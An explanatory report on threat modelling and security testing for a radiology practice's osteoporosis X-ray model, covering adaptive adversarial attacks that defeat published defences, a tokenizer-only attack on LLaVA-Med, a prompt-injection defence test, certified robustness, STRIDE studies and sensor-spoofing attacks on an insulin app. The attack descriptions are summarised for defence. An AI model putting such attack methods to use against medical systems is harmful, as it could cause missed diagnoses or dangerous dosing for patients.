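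Three of the defences retrained parts of the tokenizer on attacked images. Their AUC was 0.858 to 0.996 against attacks that ignored the defence. When the attacker calculated gradients through the defended system, the AUC fell to about 0 on three of the four tokenizers, meaning almost every diseased image scored below almost every healthy one. The fourth tokenizer's AUC was between 0.014 and 0.781 on two of the three image collections. The tests used only 128 images from each collection and had no confidence intervals, but a fall from near 1 to near 0 is too large to be due to chance.

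One of Loughzali and colleagues' attacks needed only a tokenizer's public weights, not the question, the right answer or the rest of the model. In a test on 99 images and questions, it left LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model built on that tokenizer, with about 1 per cent of its answers correct. The osteoporosis network has no tokenizer, but it does have public layers, so the practice should test an attack calculated from those downloaded layers alone.

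*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a way to detect attacked images instead. The software adds faint random noise to an image and compares the model's scores before and after. A genuine image's score should hardly change, while an attacked image's score tends to return to its value before the attack. Across nine models and four kinds of attack, the detector caught 94.8 per cent of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0 per cent of genuine ones. At 60 X-rays a day, that would be about two false alarms.

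The 94.8 per cent figure excludes failed attacks and images the model already got wrong. On one chest X-ray model, the detector caught 86.1 per cent when the test included all 624 images, although missing a failed attack does little harm. A bigger problem is that Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their detector but report no attempt to craft one. One obvious method to try is averaging over random noise. *When Background Matters* (2026) describes an attack on medical vision-language models that still worked after the researchers added noise to the images.

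*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection on 100 medical questions. Three fixed attacks designed around the defence succeeded in 3 to 14 per cent of cases, compared with 19 to 52 per cent without it. An attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the answers succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent, compared with 54 to 84 per cent without it. The defence helps, but a hospital that tried only the fixed attacks would greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

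### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training means attacking the model during training and teaching it the right answers for the attacked images. It looks for the weights *θ* that solve:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

For each X-ray *x*, the inner step finds the change *δ* that increases the loss *L* most, with no pixel changing by more than *ε*. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

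Athalye and colleagues found that this defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients, but the model they tested still classified only 47 per cent of attacked photographs correctly when each pixel could change by about eight grey levels. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) shows how much the limit matters. One of its networks, trained on both ordinary and attacked photographs, had these results:

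| Largest change, in grey levels | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 80.4 |
| 4 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 43.5 |

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks, but its protection does not extend to other kinds of attack, and it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) says this loss of accuracy is usual in medical imaging too, although ENISA claims there is none.

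Even a small loss can outweigh the benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ordinary model has a sensitivity of 90 per cent without an attack and 5 per cent under attack, while adversarial training changes these to 86 and 60 per cent. Without any attacks, the new model misses 40 more of every 1,000 patients with osteoporosis. It misses fewer overall only if attackers alter the X-rays of more than about 7 per cent of those patients:

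0.04 · (1 − *a*) < 0.55 · *a*, so *a* > 0.068

Here *a* is the share of diseased patients whose X-rays an attacker alters. For a small practice that accepts images only from its own scanner, 7 per cent seems far too high. Protecting the route from the scanner to the model would prevent many of the same attacks without making the model less accurate.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of this guarantee. The software makes many copies of the X-ray, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The answer stays the same for any change shorter than:

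*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Here *p*_A is the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*_B is that of the next most common. In practice the software uses cautious estimates, low for *p*_A and high for *p*_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

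To measure the length of a change, the software squares the change in each pixel, adds the squares and takes the square root. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives these lengths:

| Change | Length | Within 0.32? |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel, by 80 grey levels | 0.31 | Yes |
| 6,000 pixels, by one grey level each | 0.30 | Yes |
| All 50,176 pixels, by one grey level each | 0.88 | No |
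| A white patch of 20 × 20 pixels on mid-grey | 10 | No |

The guarantee therefore does not cover even the attack in the earlier linear example, which changed every pixel by one grey level. More noise would increase the radius if the model still gave consistent answers, but *σ* = 0.25 is already about 64 grey levels, which could hide the fine bone structure that the model needs. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of a large set of photographs at a radius of 0.5.

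Using more copies can also increase the radius, but slowly. With 100 copies and a 0.1 per cent risk that the certificate is wrong, the radius cannot exceed about 0.38 at this noise level, even if every copy gives the same answer. Reaching 0.88 would take about 31,000 copies, all giving the same answer.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Loughzali and colleagues certified at least 98 per cent of the images in two collections for one tokenizer, while its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A model that called every patient "normal" would be certified every time. An altered X-ray can be certified too, and *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the radius around an altered image to measure the strength of an attack. A large radius around a new X-ray is therefore no evidence that the X-ray is genuine.

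Many realistic attacks fall outside the guarantee. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) notes that adversarial patches can look like scanner defects, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses an image generator to create altered X-rays. Erasing the signs of disease usually changes an image by much more than 0.32. The guarantee also does not cover a false age, a swapped patient, a poisoned model or a score altered on its way back.

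### What no successes in 300 attempts means

Suppose the tester attacks 300 X-rays from different patients and every attack fails. If 1 per cent of attacks succeeded, 300 attempts would produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 1 per cent.

The calculation assumes independent attempts. Ten attacks on each of 30 X-rays are not 300 independent attempts, because if one attack fails on an X-ray, a similar one is more likely to fail too. The results are also much weaker for small groups. If the 300 patients include only 30 young men, the attack success rate for young men could still be as high as 9.5 per cent.

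The 1 per cent limit applies only to the attacks the tester used and to X-rays like those in the test. The defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their inventors' tests. An attacker with a copy of the model can try many X-rays in private and use only those that work. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63 per cent.

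### Testing the device and the people who use it

A model test usually starts by giving the model an altered X-ray. It does not show whether an attacker could get that X-ray to the model, or how the radiologist would respond to the model's output. Two other tests cover these steps.

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the whole system within agreed limits. They look for weak passwords, open ports, unpatched software and ways to reach the model file. ENISA recommends regular security audits of the databases, the model server and the workstation. It adds that testing scanners takes special expertise, because a scanner's hardware and built-in software can differ from an ordinary computer's. The testers should examine components that could give an attacker administrator access.

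In a red-team exercise with clinicians, the organisers play the attacker while radiologists work through old X-rays with known diagnoses. The organisers change some of the model's scores, swap two patients' results or make the model unavailable. They record whether the radiologists notice, whom they tell and which diagnoses they get wrong. The radiologists should agree to take part but not know which cases have been altered, and the exercise should never affect a real patient's care.

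| STRIDE category | Model test | Penetration test | Exercise with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Not covered | Can a laptop pose as the scanner? | Do staff question a caller who claims to be from IT support? |
| Tampering | Does an altered X-ray change the score? | Can an intruder alter X-rays, labels or the model? | Does the radiologist notice a false score? |
| Repudiation | Not covered | Can an intruder delete log entries? | Can staff show afterwards who saw which score? |
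| Information disclosure | Do scores reveal training data or help someone copy the model? | Can an intruder read patients' files? | Do staff give patient data to an impostor? |
| Denial of service | Do some images take far too long to score? | Can an intruder stop a copy of the server? | Can staff work safely without the model? |
| Elevation of privilege | Covered only if the team counts evasion here | Can an ordinary account gain administrator rights? | Mostly not covered |

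The results are most useful together. Suppose the penetration testers find a way to alter X-rays, 60 of 100 altered X-rays from diseased patients score below the threshold in the model test, and radiologists in the exercise miss a third of those 60. An attacker who altered 100 such X-rays would cause about 20 missed diagnoses. If the practice blocked that way of altering X-rays, the attack would fail even though the model was no more robust.

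### ENISA's trade-offs

Testing and the controls that follow from it have drawbacks. ENISA describes security, privacy and performance as three variables that an organisation has to balance, and says that gains in security and privacy often reduce performance.

| Control | Benefit | Cost, according to ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits and updates | Fewer known flaws | Hours without the system; a faulty update could cause wrong diagnoses |
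| Training data from several types of scanner | A model that works in real conditions | More personal data to collect |
| Strict access rights | Fewer people can reach patients' data | Staff may be unable to get in quickly to fix a failure |
| Detailed logs | Evidence of who did what | More personal data in the logs, and extra work for the system |
| Pseudonymised records | Less exposure of patients' identities | Slower investigation after an attack |
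| Confidential model documentation | Less information for an attacker | Possible conflict with the duty to be transparent to patients |
| Deleting old data | Less data for a thief to steal | Fewer images for training |

ENISA worries more about a faulty update than about the hours the model is offline, because radiologists can work without the model but a broken one may mislead them. The practice should therefore run its usual accuracy test after a security update, before the model goes back into use.

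Privacy also limits the testing. To measure sensitivity under attack for young men on an older scanner, the practice needs enough X-rays from such patients and must record their age, sex and scanner type. ENISA suggests that the practice could keep training data for two years. If the same limit applied to the test images, the practice would lose the fixed set it uses to compare a new model with older ones. It could ask for permission to keep a small test set for longer, or replace the images gradually and test both the old and the new model on each new set.

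## Does STRIDE find the threats that matter?

The radiology practice can only plan defences and tests for threats that someone has written down. Later steps are unlikely to catch a threat the analyst overlooks, and wrongly listed threats waste the time of the people who have to deal with them. Researchers have measured both kinds of error, mostly in studies of students.

### How much analysts overlook

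The first such study was Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen's *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015). Over two years, ten teams of master's students analysed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet, using the 12 trees of example threats that come with STRIDE. Two security experts decided which branches of the trees applied to the system and checked each team's report against them.

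On average, 81 per cent of the threats a team reported were correct, but teams found only 36 per cent of the threats that applied. The best team found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while the worst found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more threats. In a third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls, and did slightly worse.

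The students missed denial-of-service threats most often, and about half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong. They seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they took longer to decide they had finished.

| Study | Participants | Reported threats that were correct | Existing threats found |
|---|---|---|---|
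| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students | 76% | 31% |
| *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, per element | 110 students across both variants | 62% | 62% |
| The same experiment, per interaction | | 58% | 49% |
| *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, per element | 45 students across both variants | 40% | Not measured |
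| The same replication, per interaction | | 43% | Not measured |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable because Scandariato and colleagues counted each kind of threat once, while the 2018 experiment had a separate answer key for each diagram. The replication's figures may be low partly because its students worked mostly in pairs for about two hours, whereas the original teams were larger and had about four hours. The researchers also marked a threat as wrong if the students left out its description or the assumptions behind it, so the score partly reflects how completely students filled in the forms.

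In the replication, the per-interaction teams found more correct threats per hour (3.57 against 2.5), the reverse of the original result, but neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence that the per-element method finds more of the existing threats therefore still comes from only one experiment. That is weak evidence for choosing it, although it remains the simpler method for a practice without a security specialist.

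An answer key also contains only the threats its makers knew about. Scandariato and colleagues took theirs from STRIDE's threat trees, so an attack missing from those trees could not count as overlooked. The same problem limits Jaal and Bahsi's survey, in which four experts approved a finished list.

Professionals may do better than students, but even a correct list of threats can have the wrong emphasis. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed one group of industry experts using STRIDE, which ranks threats only at the end, and another using a variant that considers risk from the start. The risk-first group found twice as many high-priority threats. The STRIDE group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. This was a small case study, but it suggests that the radiology practice should discuss how patients could be injured before filling in the table.

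### Analyses drafted by language models

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two threat modelling tools on two programs whose makers had deliberately added security flaws, so the results could be checked against a known list. One program runs on a cloud service and has 7 known flaws. The other is an imitation bank with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both programs to Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool and to ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses the language model GPT-5. An expert then judged which flaws each tool's threats covered.

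| Tool and input | Cloud program | Imitation bank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, least documentation | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, some added documentation | Not needed | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | Not needed | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | Not needed | 58 of 63 |

Microsoft's tool missed all 10 AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best versions covered them all. The difference may be due more to ThreMoLIA's catalogues of attacks on AI than to its language model, and an analyst could consult such catalogues by hand.

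The scores also don't penalise false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would get full marks, even though the radiologist in charge of the project would have to review them all. Adamov and colleagues renamed the programs in case they were in GPT-5's training data, but this helps only if the model didn't recognise the designs.

Merging two results caught more of the flaws than either one alone. The two versions missed 9 and 11 of the bank's flaws, including 5 that both missed. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 2 of the same flaws. Running the same tool again is therefore a weaker check than one would expect from its separate scores, and a person with a different background might add more.

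Language models have also struggled to sort threats into categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models chose the right STRIDE category for mobile network threats 72 per cent of the time. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) used only six threats, one for each category, and describes models inventing content, using labels outside the six categories, and giving explanations that contradicted the chosen label. A wrong label matters less than a missing threat, since experts disagree about which category evasion belongs in. But a contradictory explanation could lead the practice to choose the wrong defence.

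### Attackers who come in through other devices

A more basic objection is that STRIDE does not account for attackers who exploit peripheral devices, such as the sensors that feed a model. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*. They reviewed 20 FDA-authorised devices and found known security flaws in equipment that worked with several of them. One product is used to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs. Its manufacturer had assessed the software's security but not the camera's, and the camera came with a Windows 7 computer that had known flaws.

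The case study is a phone app that advises people with diabetes on insulin. A sensor on the body measures blood sugar and sends readings to the app by Bluetooth, and a model predicts the level 30 minutes ahead. The attacker wants the model to predict high blood sugar when the real level is normal or low, so that the patient takes too much insulin, which can be fatal.

The commercial app's model is secret, so the researchers used a published one and data from six patients. They assumed that the attacker could change only the sensor's readings but could see other data on the phone, such as meals and insulin doses. Software then searched for false readings that would mislead the model while staying within a range that real patients reach. The table shows how often this search succeeded, from the most resistant patient to the most vulnerable.

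| Real blood sugar | Before eating | After a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4–100% | 44.2–97.9% |
| Low | 72.4–100% | 28.0–100% |

The researchers altered stored data and cited earlier work for the claim that an attacker could break into the Bluetooth connection. They also required every false reading to be in the high range. A model that predicts high blood sugar from high readings is doing roughly what it should, and a simple formula would probably make the same mistake. The case study is good evidence that a false sensor reading can endanger a patient, but weaker evidence of a flaw specific to machine learning.

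A defender of STRIDE can reply that the analyst only has to draw the sensor, the phone and the connection between them, then use the standard table to check whether someone could tamper with the readings in transit. Elnawawy and colleagues accept that these changes count as tampering, but complain that the category does not explain how an attacker would make them. They do not analyse a STRIDE diagram of the app, so they have not shown that a competent analyst would miss the attack.

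The reply is right about the connection but less convincing about the sensor. Another company makes the sensor, so an analyst could justifiably draw it as an external entity and check it only for spoofing and repudiation. Nobody would then check whether malware inside a genuine sensor could send false values. Drawing the sensor as a process solves this, even though the app's maker does not control it.

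The app's maker also cannot know which sensor each patient will buy. The commercial app works with nine models of continuous sensor and many ordinary meters, and each may have its own flaws. A diagram can show a generic sensor, but someone still has to look up the flaws in the real sensors and decide which ones to support.

Combinations of flaws are even harder to find. Reading a patient's meal times from the phone looks like a minor privacy breach. But an attacker who can also change the sensor's readings could use those times to choose false values that the app will accept. An analyst who takes one element at a time would record two separate threats and might rank the privacy breach far too low.

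In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) point out that a sensor can reasonably be a process, a data store or an external entity, and that an analyst who is unsure may leave it out of the data flow diagram. They add a symbol for links to the physical world and another for connections such as USB. In an experiment, 12 students used the extended diagram and 14 used the ordinary one to analyse a wearable health monitor. The results suggest that the new symbols help people find more attacks.

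The osteoporosis diagram has a gap of this kind. It shows the scanner but not the memory sticks that new patients use to bring in old X-rays, because ENISA's description does not mention them. The practice would find that threat by watching a receptionist for a morning, and could then easily analyse it with STRIDE.

### Starting from the injury

Much of the same team proposes a method that begins at the other end. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, use System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec), which treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws who or what controls each part of the system and what information those decisions depend on. For the osteoporosis system, the analysis could go like this:

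1. Choose an injury: a patient breaks a hip that treatment might have prevented.
2. Identify the unsafe decision: the radiologist records healthy bone.
3. List what could lead to it: a false low score, another patient's score on the screen, or too much trust in a model that is wrong.
4. Trace each cause back through the workstation, the network, the model and the scanner to a weakness that someone could exploit.

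The third step includes the radiologist's judgement, which a STRIDE analyst would pass over because the method checks people only for spoofing and repudiation.

Mitra and colleagues automate parts of this work. Their tools search public records for known flaws in each connected device, and a language model drafts the steps of an attack for a person to check. For an insulin system, they started from dangerously low blood sugar and arrived at a nine-step attack through the patient's home Wi-Fi. They also drew the control structure of ABMD, a program that calculates bone density and so closely resembles the osteoporosis tool.

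They cite FDA records to support the approach. Between 2015 and 2024, the agency received over 1,460 reports of adverse events involving devices with machine learning. About 92 per cent described malfunctions and 7.8 per cent described injuries. About 61 per cent of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or missed findings, and the most common single problem was a poor-quality image. The reports do not establish what caused an event and are not a count of attacks, but they show that bad input is a common problem even when nobody intends it.

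In a separate review of 15 devices, the team judged that 11 were open to false data from outside. They matched published attacks with known flaws, without breaking into the devices. They also found that the public summaries for over 65 per cent of authorised devices described no security assessment or an inadequate one, though a company may have done more than its summary mentions.

Mitra and colleagues do not compare their method with STRIDE on the same system, so their work doesn't show which finds more threats. A small practice could use both with little effort by filling in the STRIDE table, then working back from the two or three worst injuries to check whether every cause is already in the table.

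### One threat, three more methods

Other methods add detail to threats that STRIDE has already found. One of the 28 threats to the osteoporosis system was that repeated queries could reveal whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data. This falls under STRIDE's information disclosure category.

LINDDUN, the privacy method, separates several problems within it, using seven categories: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. The attack fits detectability, because the attacker learns that a record exists without reading it. Two other problems can exist without any attack: patients may not know that their X-rays train a model (unawareness), and the practice may have kept the images longer than allowed (non-compliance).

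LINDDUN also treats being unable to deny an action as a threat, whereas STRIDE treats being able to deny it as one. A detailed log that helps the practice in court also proves that a particular patient came for an examination, so the practice has to decide how long it needs that proof.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. An analyst who consults it may list membership inference, the attack in this example, as well as stolen files. The analyst still has to judge how much harm the attack could do at this practice.

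An attack tree shows what has to be true at the same time. To learn whether a patient's X-ray was in the training data, the attacker needs all of the following:

- a copy of that X-ray;
- a way to get scores, through a stolen password, a bribed member of staff or a copy of the model file;
- scores precise enough to distinguish training images from others.

The tree shows that rounding the scores hinders someone with a stolen password, but an attacker who has copied the model file can still calculate exact scores. The practice would also have to protect the file.

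There is little evidence that attack trees find more threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites an experiment in which attack trees outperformed misuse cases (written descriptions of how someone could abuse a system), but the difference could have been due to chance. Attack trees and STRIDE also overlap, because STRIDE's own catalogue consists of trees.

### Harms that need no attacker

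Some of the ways a diagnostic model can hurt people have no place in STRIDE, because nobody has to attack anything. A model's accuracy can drift as scanners and patients change. It can perform worse for a group that was rare in the training data, or radiologists can rely on it too much. Each of these also has a version with an attacker:

| Harm | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
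| Drift | A new scanner produces brighter images, and the scores fall | Someone changes the scanner's settings to lower the scores |
| Biased performance | The training set contains too few young men | A radiologist deliberately mislabels women's X-rays |
| Over-reliance | A radiologist accepts the model's honest mistake | An attacker falsifies scores on borderline X-rays, where the radiologist is likeliest to give way |

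The middle column belongs in the safety analysis. By testing the model on recent patients, the practice can estimate how often these failures happen. That provides the kind of probability needed for an ISO 14971 risk estimate, which nobody can supply for a deliberate attack. The remedies are also clinical and statistical: more images of young men, regular accuracy checks, and a first reading without the score. Stretching the six STRIDE categories to cover these failures, as Mauri and Damiani did when they counted a useless model as unavailable, would make a security specialist responsible for problems that a password or a signature cannot fix.

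The right-hand column belongs in the threat model. According to Mitra and colleagues, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance includes model bias and performance drift among the risks an attacker could cause.

Staff who notice a problem will not know whether it is a fault or an attack. If the model starts to miss osteoporosis in young men, the cause could be a new scanner or a dishonest labeller, and the model's scores would look the same in either case. The practice should therefore save copies of the old model, the training labels and the logs before it retrains, because retraining may hide the fault and overwrite the evidence of an attack.
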